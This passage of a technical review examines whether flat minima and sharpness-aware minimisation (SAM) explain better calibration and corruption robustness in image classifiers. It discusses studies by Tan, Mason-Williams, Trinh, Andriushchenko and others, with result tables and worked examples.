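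In real networks, which fit thousands of images with shared weights, the measured effect is the opposite. Tan and colleagues trained ResNet-20 and ResNet-56 with radii from 0.02 to 0.2, and the entropy of the predictions rose with the radius in both networks on both CIFAR datasets. As the radius increased, ECE on CIFAR-10 fell and then rose. This pattern would be expected if a larger radius lowers confidence, which improves calibration until the network becomes underconfident.

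CSAM adds a second such control. It takes the same step uphill, but if the true class's probability there is above one half, it divides the image's loss by $(1+\tilde p)^{\gamma}$. With $\gamma=1$, an image with $\tilde p=0.9$ counts for 53% of its usual weight, and with $\gamma=2$ for 28%. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, ECE depended on both settings, while accuracy stayed between 94.6% and 94.9%:

| Radius $\rho$ | $\gamma=0$ (SAM) | $\gamma=0.5$ | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=1.5$ | $\gamma=2$ |
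|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.77% | 1.46% | 1.09% | 0.66% | 0.65% |
| 0.1 | 0.82% | 0.54% | 0.69% | 1.34% | 2.04% |

More down-weighting kept helping at the smaller radius but soon did harm at the larger one, which Tan and colleagues attribute to penalising the images too much. Getting the best from CSAM therefore means tuning the radius and the down-weighting together on held-out images, which is similar to fitting a temperature but takes more compute.

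### Two ways to lower sharpness

The entropy argument concerns a single uphill step during training and doesn't use the flatness of the minimum where training ends. *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (Singh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2025) provides a better way to analyze what SAM changes. To first order in $\rho$, SAM adds a penalty of $\rho\|\nabla L\|$ to the loss, and the gradient of that penalty is $\rho$ times the Hessian times the direction of the step. The Hessian has two parts, so the penalty works in two ways. SAM changes the predicted probabilities through the Gauss–Newton part (the logit path) and changes how strongly the logits respond to the weights through the other part (the functional path).

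Singh and colleagues point out that overconfidence is an easy but spurious way to make progress on the logit path, since rising confidence alone shrinks the Gauss–Newton part. In the two-weight example, moving only one ingredient of the gradient uphill at a time separates the paths. Moving only the probabilities, which is the logit path, raises the gradient for each weight from 0.0360 to 0.0413 and so strengthens the push towards confidence. Moving only the logit derivatives has a smaller, opposite effect, lowering the gradient to 0.0353.

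In larger networks, the balance between the two paths depends on the task. Singh and colleagues measured the contribution of each while training transformers with AdamW. In image classification on ImageNet and on JFT, a much larger collection, the contributions were of similar size for most of training. In language modelling, the logit path dominated almost completely, and SAM gave worse validation results than AdamW. The two paths tended to oppose each other in both settings.

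If the logit path tends to make classifiers overconfident, it does not easily explain why SAM lowers confidence. SAM's calibration gains on images may therefore depend on the functional path outweighing the logit path there. Training image classifiers with Functional-SAM, which Singh and colleagues propose for language models, could test this. Functional-SAM removes the logit path by computing the logit derivatives at the uphill weights but the prediction errors at the original weights. If the gains come from the functional path, classifiers trained this way should be at least as well calibrated as those trained with SAM.

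### Whether flatness is the cause

Tan and colleagues measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue for ResNet-56 networks trained on CIFAR-100 in five ways:

| Training | ECE | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 13.03% | 632 ± 87 |
| Label smoothing | 2.31% | 584 ± 52 |
| Focal loss | 1.85% | 497 ± 22 |
| SAM | 1.27% | 178 ± 13 |
| CSAM | 1.08% | 148 ± 10 |

They take this as a sign that flatter networks are better calibrated, and the order of the rows does agree. The sizes of the changes don't. Label smoothing removed 82% of the calibration error while sharpness fell by 8%, less than the spread between SGD runs. SAM then had less than a third of label smoothing's sharpness, but an ECE only about one point lower. Most of the improvement in calibration was thus available with hardly any flattening. (Focal loss makes the same point less safely, because another table in the paper gives it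 an ECE of 8.25% on the same network and data.)

The table suggests that SAM flattens these networks more than superficially. Lower confidence on its own tends to raise curvature in a well-fitted network, so if SAM made these networks both less confident and much flatter, their logits probably became less sensitive to the weights. A change in the size of the weights could also contribute to the flattening, since batch normalisation makes the measured curvature depend on that size.

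Even when SAM finds flat minima, their flatness may not be the reason they generalize well. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, showed this for networks small enough to analyse. Each input was a list of 1s and −1s, and the correct output was the product of the first two numbers. They used squared error, measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, and trained with SAM on one example at a time.

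In a network with one hidden layer and no additive constants, all the flattest solutions provably generalise, given enough training examples. When a constant is added to each hidden unit's input, one of the flattest solutions generalises perfectly, but another memorises the training set, using a separate hidden unit for each example, and fails on every input it hasn't seen. SAM failed to find a solution that generalises in this second network.

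A third design also divides the hidden layer's outputs by their combined length. Some of the flattest solutions fail on new inputs with this design too, but SAM reliably found ones that generalise. Since the good and bad solutions were equally flat, something else about SAM must have steered training towards the good ones. Wen and colleagues studied accuracy on artificial data, so the result doesn't carry over directly to ECE, but it does show that we can't assume SAM's improvements come from flatness.

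Experiments on larger networks raise the same doubt. *Momentum-SAM* (2024) describes a method that needs less computation than SAM and takes its uphill step along the optimiser's momentum. SAM reached the lowest sharpness in the gradient direction, while the momentum method reached the lowest in random directions. The paper concludes that the reduction in sharpness can't fully explain why either method generalises better. In the experiments by Mason-Williams and colleagues, SAM often raised measured sharpness.

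### A related case in prompt tuning

The most direct claim that flatness itself improves calibration comes from work on a different kind of classifier, CLIP, which compares an image with a text prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a cat". Test-time prompt tuning adjusts the prompt for each test image, without labels, to make the prediction more certain. Jang, Jeon and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* that this tuning raised accuracy over ten datasets from 63.4% to 64.6%, but also raised ECE from 4.7% to 11.7%.

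They sorted the test images by the sharpness of the loss around each tuned prompt and split them into three equal groups. The flattest group had the lowest ECE under every tuning method they compared. However, each image has its own prompt, so the groups also contain different images. The loss is the entropy of CLIP's prediction, and its shape depends on how confident that prediction is. The flattest group may consist largely of easy images on which high confidence is justified.

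The averages for whole methods fit the claim only in part:

| Tuning method | Accuracy | ECE | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.62% | 11.67% | 1.23 |
| With adaptive SAM | 64.18% | 9.78% | 1.12 |
| With SAM | 61.59% | 4.15% | 0.78 |
| O-TPT | 64.12% | 4.46% | 1.16 |
| Flat starting prompt | 65.37% | 4.13% | 0.52 |

O-TPT adds a penalty that spreads the classes' text features apart. It removed more than 60% of the calibration error while sharpness fell by only 6%. Adaptive SAM gave flatter prompts than O-TPT but more than twice its expected calibration error (ECE). SAM lowered both sharpness and ECE but left accuracy below that of untuned CLIP.

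Jang and colleagues tried to separate O-TPT's penalty from its effect on flatness by applying the penalty and the entropy loss in two successive steps instead of together. ECE then stayed at 11.8 to 12.6% and sharpness at 1.22 to 1.26, which they take as evidence that flatness is what matters. But the joint version, which did lower ECE, had a sharpness of 1.16, so a difference of about 5% in sharpness would have to explain a difference of more than 60% in ECE. The two procedures also produce different prompts.

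The paper's own method, which prepares a starting prompt in a flat region before any tuning, had the best accuracy and the lowest ECE of the five methods. It trains the prompt so that its text features change little under small random changes and stay close to the original features. The second requirement alone lowered ECE to 7.05%, and adding the first, the flatness requirement, lowered it to 4.13%.

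## Matched-seed comparisons of trained networks

SAM experiments compare training methods, often without measuring the sharpness of the resulting networks. A more direct test is to train many networks with different recipes, measure how sharp each one is, and check whether the flatter ones do better. In the workshop paper *Explicit Regularisation, Sharpness and Calibration*, Mason-Williams, Ekholm and Huszár (2024) did this by varying explicit regularisation, the techniques deliberately used to reduce overfitting. None of the flatness measures they surveyed correlated positively with generalisation or calibration. The correlation was often negative, and well-calibrated networks were usually at sharper minima than the baselines.

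Israel Mason-Williams then ran a larger study with two other co-authors, first posted in October 2025 and since revised. They also tested the networks on corrupted images and measured agreement between networks, which makes their study the most direct test of whether flatness predicts reliability.

### One starting point, six recipes

The experiments covered ResNet-18 and VGG19 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and a vision transformer on the two CIFAR datasets. Each pairing of architecture and dataset used six training recipes: a baseline without regularisation, weight decay, data augmentation, and each of these three with SAM added. Every recipe ran with ten random seeds, for 100 epochs each. For a given seed, all six networks started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order, so a lucky start could not favour one recipe. On TinyImageNet, the networks started from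 weights pretrained on ImageNet, and only the new last layer was initialised randomly.

The researchers measured the Fisher–Rao norm, Relative Flatness and the average-case loss rise on the training images, using augmented images for the networks trained with augmentation. They compared each recipe with the baseline in a paired Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences between same-seed networks by size and compares the total rank of the positive differences with that of the negative ones. The effect size is the gap between the two totals divided by their sum, so it is 1 if every pair differs in the same direction. If a recipe made no difference, all ten pairs would change in a given direction by chance once in 1,024 experiments.

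The tests appear to be one-sided. With ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, augmentation raised prediction disagreement from 38.5% to 54.4%, with almost no variation around either average, yet the researchers mark it as not significant. A change marked this way can therefore be a clear deterioration, so the averages are a safer guide than the tests.

### ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10

The main results come from networks trained with batches of 256 images and a learning rate of 0.001. Training accuracy here is the test accuracy plus the generalisation gap.

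| Recipe | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | ECE | Corruption accuracy | Disagreement | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative Flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 0.186 | 58.6% | 28.2% | 0.032 | 35 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.108 | 66.3% | 16.8% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 0.174 | 58.6% | 28.1% | 0.065 | 60 |
| Weight decay + SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 0.096 | 67.1% | 16.2% | 0.127 | 89 |
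| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 0.077 | 68.8% | 12.1% | 3.940 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation + SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 0.014 | 71.4% | 6.9% | 5.571 | 4,971 |

The baseline was the flattest network by all three measures, yet no other recipe did clearly worse than it on any outcome. Augmentation with SAM did best on all four outcomes, with a Fisher–Rao norm about 174 times the baseline's. The average-case loss rise was also smallest for the baseline (0.000014), but it was larger for augmentation alone than for augmentation with SAM.

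Much of the gain in calibration comes from higher accuracy. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That gives a mean confidence of about 0.91 for the baseline and 0.92 for augmentation with SAM, so the best-calibrated network was about as confident on test images as the worst-calibrated one but right far more often. Augmentation alone cut ECE and the error rate in almost the same proportion, since ECE was 0.66 times the error rate without it and 0.68 times with it. Adding SAM to augmentation cut ECE by more than 80% but the error rate by only about a fifth.

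### Flatter baselines do better

The baseline in this table is a weak one. Mason-Williams and colleagues wanted a controlled comparison rather than the highest possible accuracy, but they also trained every recipe with a higher learning rate and a smaller batch. These are the unregularised ResNet-18 networks at the four settings:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Test accuracy | ECE | Corruption accuracy | Disagreement | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative Flatness |
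|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 0.186 | 58.6% | 28.2% | 0.032 | 34.6 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 76.7% | 0.154 | 63.0% | 22.7% | 0.013 | 27.9 |
| 256 | 0.01 | 83.8% | 0.109 | 70.8% | 13.8% | 0.015 | 16.6 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 85.0% | 0.109 | 72.0% | 12.5% | 0.003 | 8.8 |

Here the results match what supporters of flatness expect. As Relative Flatness falls, meaning the minimum is flatter, accuracy, robustness and agreement all improve, and ECE improves until the last step, where it stays level. The VGG19 results are similar. The flattest baseline by Fisher–Rao norm was also the most accurate and best calibrated, and the sharpest was the worst on every outcome.

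In the same study, among unregularised networks that differ in learning rate and batch size, the flatter ones do better. But at any one setting, regularised networks usually do better than unregularised ones, even though they are sharper. Because of such reversals, Mason-Williams and colleagues advise comparing sharpness only between networks with matched architectures and training settings.

Matched comparisons don't always support the paper's conclusion, though. At the higher learning rate, adding SAM to augmentation made ResNet-18 flatter by every measure. With batches of 256, the Fisher–Rao norm fell from 2.39 to 1.17, Relative Flatness from 1,605 to 1,173 and the average-case loss rise from 0.109 to 0.023. Accuracy rose from 92.1% to 93.1%, and ECE fell from 0.056 to 0.037. Batches of 128 showed the same pattern and gave the highest accuracy of any CIFAR-10 network in the study, 93.3%.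 Among the study's strongest networks, then, SAM lowered sharpness and improved all four outcomes, consistent with the flat-minima hypothesis. All of these networks were still much sharper than the unregularised baselines.

### Where sharper networks did no better

Weight decay on its own is the clearest exception. In the main CIFAR-10 results, it doubled the Fisher–Rao norm and improved ECE, but accuracy, corruption accuracy and disagreement barely changed. For VGG19 trained with a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 256, weight decay raised the norm from 0.004 to 5.1, the highest of the six recipes, and gave the worst results of the six on all four outcomes. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 83.6%, and disagreement rose from 11.9% to 18.4%.

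On CIFAR-100, the recipes with the best calibration and the best accuracy were different. Four of the ResNet-18 results show this:

| Recipe | Test accuracy | ECE | Corruption accuracy | Disagreement | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 53.0% | 0.220 | 38.8% | 45.2% | 0.294 |
| SAM | 55.6% | 0.191 | 41.9% | 41.0% | 0.399 |
| Weight decay | 52.1% | 0.099 | 37.9% | 47.4% | 0.861 |
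| Augmentation + SAM | 70.5% | 0.145 | 45.4% | 26.9% | 4.179 |

Weight decay more than halved ECE, giving the lowest value of all six recipes, but slightly worsened the other three outcomes. VGG19 on CIFAR-100 was also best calibrated with weight decay alone. The VGG19 networks trained with SAM were sharper and better calibrated than the baseline, but their accuracy was 56.1%, down from 57.5%. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that SAM may have been too strong for that network. SAM also made the transformer sharper on CIFAR-10, raising its Fisher–Rao norm sevenfold, while ECE fell from 0.308 to 0.276 and accuracy fell by one point.

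The TinyImageNet results depart furthest from the main pattern. Augmentation raised ResNet-18's Fisher–Rao norm from 0.48 to 25.9 and cut ECE from 0.257 to 0.102, but accuracy barely changed and disagreement rose by 16 points. In VGG19, augmentation raised disagreement from 23.8% to 47.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 60.4% to 57.8%, even though corruption accuracy rose from 39.1% to 42.4%. These networks had not fully fit their training images, since the ResNets still misclassified 29% of them and the VGGs 21%.

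Weight decay with SAM gave both ResNet-18 and VGG19 their highest accuracy and lowest disagreement on TinyImageNet. It left the Fisher–Rao norm near the baseline's, at 0.74 against 0.48 for ResNet-18 and 0.34 in both cases for VGG19. Mason-Williams and colleagues describe the VGG19 result as a preference for flatness and a reason for caution about general claims. However, although the best VGG19 networks were much flatter than the augmented ones, they were not measurably flatter than the baseline.

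### Changing SAM's radius

Mason-Williams and colleagues checked whether the increase in sharpness under SAM depended on one choice of radius by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with six radii, using the settings of the main table. A radius of 0 is the baseline.

| Radius $\rho$ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | ECE | Corruption accuracy | Disagreement | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative Flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
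| 0 | 100% | 72.0% | 0.186 | 58.6% | 28.2% | 0.032 | 35 |
| 0.0025 | 100% | 73.3% | 0.176 | 60.1% | 26.2% | 0.023 | 22 |
| 0.005 | 100% | 74.2% | 0.167 | 61.0% | 25.0% | 0.082 | 58 |
| 0.025 | 100% | 77.4% | 0.124 | 64.2% | 19.5% | 0.065 | 70 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 79.4% | 0.108 | 66.3% | 16.8% | 0.107 | 75 |
| 0.25 | 93.3% | 83.5% | 0.026 | 68.5% | 8.9% | 8.712 | 4,876 |
| 0.5 | 64.5% | 62.9% | 0.079 | 52.8% | 22.1% | 14.767 | 4,156 |

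The smallest radius gave the flattest networks, which beat the baseline on every outcome. A radius of 0.25 gave the best results, with a Fisher–Rao norm almost 400 times higher. At 0.5, the norm was even higher, but accuracy fell below the baseline's. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that no level of sharpness is best in general.

Training accuracy suggests a simpler description, in which the large changes in sharpness occur where the network stops fitting its training data. Up to a SAM radius of 0.05, every network fits its training set perfectly, the outcomes improve steadily, and the Fisher–Rao norm varies between 0.02 and 0.11 without a steady trend. At 0.25, SAM prevents a perfect fit and the norm jumps 81-fold. At 0.5, the network misclassifies more than a third of its training images. This underfitting happens to help on new images when it is moderate, but not when it is large.

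### Sharpness as a sign of a complex function

Mason-Williams and colleagues explain their results by the complexity of the function a network learns. On their account, a complicated function needs a sharp minimum. Regularisation pushes the network towards functions with tighter decision boundaries, and these functions can be harder to fit but perform better on new images. A sharp minimum would then indicate that the network had learned a complicated function, not that it had overfitted.

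Their first illustration uses Himmelblau's function, a standard test problem for optimisation methods, rather than a neural network. The function has four lowest points, all with the value zero, but the sum of the curvatures ranges from 108 at one to 204.5 at another. All four are equally good solutions, so a good solution doesn't have to be flat. Sharpness also varies widely between functions that have a single lowest point. The largest curvature at that point is 2 for the bowl-shaped Sphere function, $x^2+y^2$, and about 1,002 for the Rosenbrock function, which has a narrow curved valley.

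These curvatures are with respect to $x$ and $y$, but flat minima concern curvature with respect to a network's weights, so the researchers trained a small network to reproduce each function from 10,000 random points. Networks fitted to the Rosenbrock function were much sharper than those fitted to the Sphere, even when training stopped at the same loss, such as 300.

But the two functions have very different scales. With $x$ and $y$ drawn uniformly between −3.5 and 3.5, as in the experiment, a network that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of about 93 on the Sphere function and about 33 million on the Rosenbrock function. A Sphere network can therefore reach a loss of 300 without learning anything, while a Rosenbrock network must fit its function very closely. The Sphere networks would have had to learn something to reach the lower targets, but the Rosenbrock networks never reached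 those. Because networks with the same loss fit their functions so unequally, the comparison provides little evidence about complexity.

The two-circles experiment is closer to image classification. In this common toy task, the points of one class form a circle inside the circle formed by the other, and the network must find the boundary between them. Based on such synthetic tasks, Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that a function can be complex because its decision boundaries are close together, regardless of the number of classes.

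A simplified version of the task shows why closeness could matter. Suppose the network looks only at a point's distance $r$ from the centre, and the difference between its two logits is $s(r-b)$, where $b$ is the position of the boundary. If the circles are a distance $g$ apart and the boundary lies halfway between them, every point has the margin $m=sg/2$. The curvature of the loss with respect to $b$ is then

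$$p(1-p)\,s^2=\frac{4m^2\,p(1-p)}{g^2},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the true class. With a margin of 4, the curvature is 1.1 if the circles are 1 apart and 113 if they are 0.1 apart. At equal confidence, the tighter boundary really does need a sharper minimum. But if the network facing the narrow gap trains on until its margin is 10, the curvature drops to 1.8, and almost nothing of the difference remains. The complexity account is sound in this example, but one can see the effect only by comparing networks at the same confidence.

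### The random-label test

The researchers also made the learned function more complex on real images by randomising CIFAR-10 labels. The resulting steep rise in the Fisher–Rao norm is the most striking evidence for their account, but it depends on their having measured every network on the correct labels. A network near a minimum of the loss on random labels may be far from a minimum of the loss on correct ones, so the measures can reflect the steepness of a slope as well as, or instead of, the sharpness of a minimum.

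All the networks reached a loss between 0.00010 and 0.00011 on their training labels. The Fisher–Rao formula gives a norm of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 for a 21-layer network with that loss on every image, whether the labels are correct or random. So even the network trained on entirely random labels would probably have looked about as flat as the baseline if its flatness had been measured on those labels.

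The average-case loss rise has the same problem, and it doesn't increase steadily with the share of random labels. It goes from 0.000013 to 0.26 when 20% of the labels are random, peaks at 0.89 with 60%, and falls to 0.35 with 100%.

Relative Flatness is a fairer test because it doesn't depend on the labels here. It rose 40%, while the training loss rose only 9%. Slightly lower confidence can explain part of the 40% rise but probably not most of it, so memorising arbitrary labels does seem to sharpen the last layer a little. This is the study's best evidence for the complexity account, but the effect is small compared with those in the main table, where augmentation multiplied Relative Flatness by 84 and augmentation with SAM multiplied it by 144. Unless augmented images require a vastly more complex function than pure noise does, something else must cause most of the increase in the main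 table.

### Near-certainty on the training images

Confidence is the most likely explanation. A baseline loss of 0.0001 means that the network gives the true class a probability of about 0.9999 on a typical training image, and this confidence shrinks the curvature of cross-entropy whatever the network has learned. Regularised networks are less confident. Mason-Williams and colleagues give numerical training losses only for the random-label experiment and its baseline, and plot the rest, but training accuracy is consistent with this explanation. Excluding the networks trained on random labels, every recipe with a Fisher–Rao norm above 10 produced networks that misclassified more than 11% of their training images. The transformer trained on augmented CIFAR-10 images had a norm of 22.8 and misclassified 26% of them.

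A rough calculation with the Fisher–Rao formula suggests that differences in confidence alone could produce a gap in the norm about as large as the measured one. Suppose a 21-layer network gives every training image's true class the same probability and spreads the remainder evenly over the other nine classes. Its norm is 0.024 if that probability is 0.9999 and 5.4 if it is 0.95. The measured norms were 0.032 for the baseline and 5.571 for augmentation with SAM.

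In this calculation, dividing the first network's logits by 2.2 turns it into the second. No prediction would change, so its accuracy, corruption accuracy and disagreement with other networks would stay the same, but its measured sharpness would be more than 200 times higher. The flatness of the baselines may therefore be a by-product of training them to near-certainty. By the same calculation, Relative Flatness would rise 490-fold, more than three times the rise the researchers measured. The augmented networks' weights and features may thus have contributed less curvature than the baselines' did, with the networks' lower confidence more than offsetting the difference.

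This reading also explains the results that fit the complexity account worst. With weight decay on CIFAR-100, ResNet-18's mean test confidence fell from about 0.75 to 0.62, while its accuracy dropped by only one point. Lower confidence should raise sharpness and correct overconfidence without improving accuracy, robustness or agreement, and the results matched this prediction. If sharpness had marked a more complex and better function, all three should have improved too.

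An experiment outside vision, using a small GPT-2-style network trained to guess the country a name comes from, gives a similar result. Augmentation with SAM raised the network's Fisher–Rao norm from 0.044 to 1.81 and cut ECE from 0.080 to 0.016, while accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the baseline's 87.6%. Mean confidence fell by about 0.07, which is enough to explain the better calibration.

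The margin theorems in *Too Sharp, Too Sure* are also consistent with flat baselines that have poor test calibration. If SAM limits confidence, as Tan and colleagues argue, it can improve calibration while raising measured sharpness.

Confidence doesn't explain why augmentation and SAM raise accuracy on clean and corrupted images. *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* offers one possibility.

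This 2023 paper argues that low curvature is associated with good generalisation only to the extent that it is associated with a small Jacobian norm, which measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to small changes in the image. In its experiments with various regularisers, the Jacobian norm correlated better with the generalisation gap than sharpness did in every case. A regulariser could therefore help by making the outputs less sensitive to the image, whatever its effect on sharpness.

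In the abstract they posted in October 2025, Mason-Williams and colleagues wrote that function complexity "governs the geometry of solutions". In the current version, they describe the causal relationship between the training recipe, the learned function and the geometry of the minimum as unresolved. To separate complexity from confidence, one would have to compare the image classifiers at equal training loss, or rescale their logits to equal training confidence before measuring sharpness. The researchers matched training loss across tasks only for the toy functions, where the same loss meant very different things on different tasks.

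## Flatness and accuracy on corrupted images

The usual argument for a link between flatness and accuracy on corrupted images is that corrupting an image has the same effect on a network as changing its first-layer weights. Confidence can't connect the two the way it connects flatness to calibration, because rescaling the logits doesn't change the predicted class.

### Turning an image change into a weight change

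Suppose the first layer multiplies an image $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, and a corruption adds $d$ to the image. Then

$$W(x+d)=(W+D)\,x,\qquad D=\frac{W d\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}.$$

This works because $x^{\top}x=\|x\|^2$, so $Dx=Wd$. Many other matrices would also do, but this one is the smallest.

Suppose an image has two pixels with values 3 and 4, and a hidden unit has weights 2 and 1. The unit's weighted input is $2\times3+1\times4=10$. A corruption that adds 0.5 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.5 from the second raises this to 10.5. The formula gives weight changes of 0.06 and 0.08, which produce the same input on the clean image, since $2.06\times3+1.08\times4=10.5$. The vector of weight changes has length 0.1.

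### Where the argument breaks down

The weight change that reproduces a corruption depends on the image. For a second image with pixels 1 and 2, the same corruption should add 0.5 to the unit's input, but the change that worked for the first image adds only 0.22. Changing the weights by −0.5 and 0.5 works for both images, but this change is seven times as long as the first. For a third image, with pixels 2 and 1, it lowers the input by 0.5 instead of raising it, so no single weight change reproduces the corruption for all three images.

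Flatness, however, measures how the average loss over all images responds to a single weight change that they share. In a training set of 50,000 images, the loss on one image can rise by 5 while the average rises by only 0.0001. If flatness is averaged over random weight changes, the sharing doesn't matter, because the mean loss is the same whether the images share each random change or each gets its own. But random weight changes act like independent noise on each hidden unit, whereas a corrupted image shifts the units together in a pattern determined by $W$.

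Some corruptions are equivalent to a single weight change for all images. Adding the same amount to every pixel shifts a given hidden unit by the same amount for every image, so changing the layer's biases has the same effect. An ideal blur replaces $x$ by $Bx$, where $B$ is a fixed matrix. Since $W(Bx)=(WB)x$, the weight change $D=W(B-I)$ reproduces the blur on every image. This change can be very large. For example, a unit with weights 1 and −1 responds to the difference between two neighbouring pixels. If a blur replaces both pixels by their average, the unit receives zero, as it would if both weights were zero.

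Sharpness measures use much smaller changes to the trained weights. Even the first example's change of 0.1 is twice the usual radius of SAM and 400 times the distance in the average-case measure of Mason-Williams and colleagues, and those distances cover all the network's weights together. The scale of a two-pixel example is arbitrary, but the required weight change grows in proportion to the corruption while the radius stays fixed. Convolutional layers also apply the same few weights at every position in the image, so their weights can't change differently at each position to match noise that varies across the image.

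### Training with randomly multiplied weights

In *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024) turned the equivalence into a training method that multiplies weights instead of adding to them. In the two-pixel example, multiplying the first weight by $1+0.5/3$ and the second by $1-0.5/4$ gives 2.33 and 0.875, which again produce 10.5 on the clean image.

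Their method, Data Augmentation via Multiplicative Perturbation (DAMP), splits each batch into smaller groups, eight in these experiments. For each group, it multiplies every weight by a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1 to 0.25. These multipliers aren't computed for any real corruption. DAMP computes each group's gradient at the multiplied weights, then uses the average gradient to update the original weights. This takes about as long as ordinary training, whereas SAM takes twice as long.

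DAMP also favours a kind of flatness. For small $\sigma$, the average loss under random multipliers $\xi$ is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(w\circ\xi)\bigr]\approx L(w)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_j w_j^2H_{jj},$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The extra term is the average-case form of adaptive sharpness, in which each weight's curvature counts in proportion to the square of the weight. Adding random noise to the weights instead would penalise the plain Hessian trace. Trinh and colleagues tried this too, and it made networks only slightly more robust than ordinary training did. They also show that ASAM, the adaptive form of SAM, is the worst-case counterpart of DAMP, since it trains against the most harmful multipliers.

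The theoretical support is weaker than the experiments. For a corruption $g$ of limited size, Trinh and colleagues prove that some set of multipliers $\xi_g$ and some constant $C_g$ satisfy

$$L(w;\,g(S))\le L(w\circ\xi_g;\,S)+\frac{C_g}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

where $S$ is the clean training set and $g(S)$ its corrupted version. The proof constructs each multiplier from a ratio whose denominator is the gradient of the training loss for that weight. Near a minimum this gradient is close to zero, so the required multipliers can be enormous, while those DAMP draws are close to 1. The proof also assumes that the loss is locally convex and the network has no normalisation or attention layers. That robustness to random multipliers carries over to real corruptions is a separate assumption.

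The most reliable results come from ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs with three seeds per method. The baseline uses dropout, which switches off random units during training. ImageNet-C-bar is a later test set with ten corruptions not in ImageNet-C.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 76.4% | 38.3% | 38.4% |
| DAMP | 76.2% | 41.4% | 41.3% |
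| SAM | 76.8% | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| ASAM | 77.2% | 41.1% | 40.8% |

DAMP raised accuracy by about 3 points on both ImageNet-C and the newer set of corrupted images, so its benefit isn't specific to the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Nor does it come from better accuracy in general, because DAMP's clean accuracy was slightly below the baseline's. SAM gained about half as much on ImageNet-C and less on the newer set.

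After about 41 hours of training, a small vision transformer reached about 76% accuracy on clean images and 44 to 45% on ImageNet-C with DAMP, SAM or ASAM, compared with 71% and 33% with dropout. Each result comes from one run. The comparisons show that training networks to tolerate weight changes improves accuracy on corrupted images, but they don't include the trained networks' sharpness, so they can't show whether the flatter networks were more robust.

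### Correlations across many networks

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) measured sharpness and robustness in several large collections of networks. They calculated Kendall's rank correlation between sharpness and test error. A positive correlation means that flatter networks tend to make fewer mistakes. They compared only networks of the same design and always measured sharpness on unaugmented training images.

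One collection contained 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different amounts of augmentation, weight decay and dropout. Another contained 72 versions of CLIP, all but one fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet with different settings. The test sets contained artistic renditions (ImageNet-R), sketches (ImageNet-Sketch), natural photographs that classifiers often mislabel (ImageNet-A), and everyday objects in unusual positions (ObjectNet). None of these sets contained common corruptions.

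Adaptive sharpness still depends on confidence, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also computed it after dividing each image's logits by their standard deviation across the classes. This removes the effect of scaling up all the logits. This version appears in the table as "normalised".

| Networks and adaptive sharpness measure | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
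| Transformers, worst-case | −0.42 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.41 | −0.45 |
| Transformers, worst-case, normalised | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Transformers, average-case | −0.55 | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.57 | −0.60 |
| Transformers, average-case, normalised | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| CLIP, worst-case | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −0.58 | −0.51 |
| CLIP, worst-case, normalised | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.47 |

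Among the transformers, sharper networks did better on every test set when sharpness was measured without normalising the logits. Normalisation removed the correlation for worst-case sharpness and reversed it for average-case sharpness. For average-case sharpness without normalisation, increasing the radius from 0.05 to 0.2 changed the correlation on ImageNet-R from −0.40 to 0.26. Results from these 56 networks can therefore support either conclusion about flatness, depending on the measure and the radius.

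The negative correlations for CLIP mostly remained after normalisation, so the scale of the logits doesn't explain them. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that the learning rate does. Fine-tuning with a small learning rate produced sharper networks and preserved more of CLIP's original features, which came from a much larger dataset and work better on unfamiliar images. In this account, sharpness is a sign of a small learning rate and has no effect of its own on robustness.

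In one study, researchers trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, SAM radius, mixup and augmentation, and kept those that misclassified at most 1% of their training images. For each design, they calculated 48 correlations between sharpness and error on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, using different sharpness measures and radii. For the ResNets, 24 correlations were positive, 23 were negative and one was zero, with a range from −0.62 to 0.24. The measures that ignore the size of the weights all gave small positive correlations, while most of the adaptive measures gave negative ones. For the transformers, 47 of the 48 correlations were negative, including all 16 with normalised logits, and the other was 0.08.

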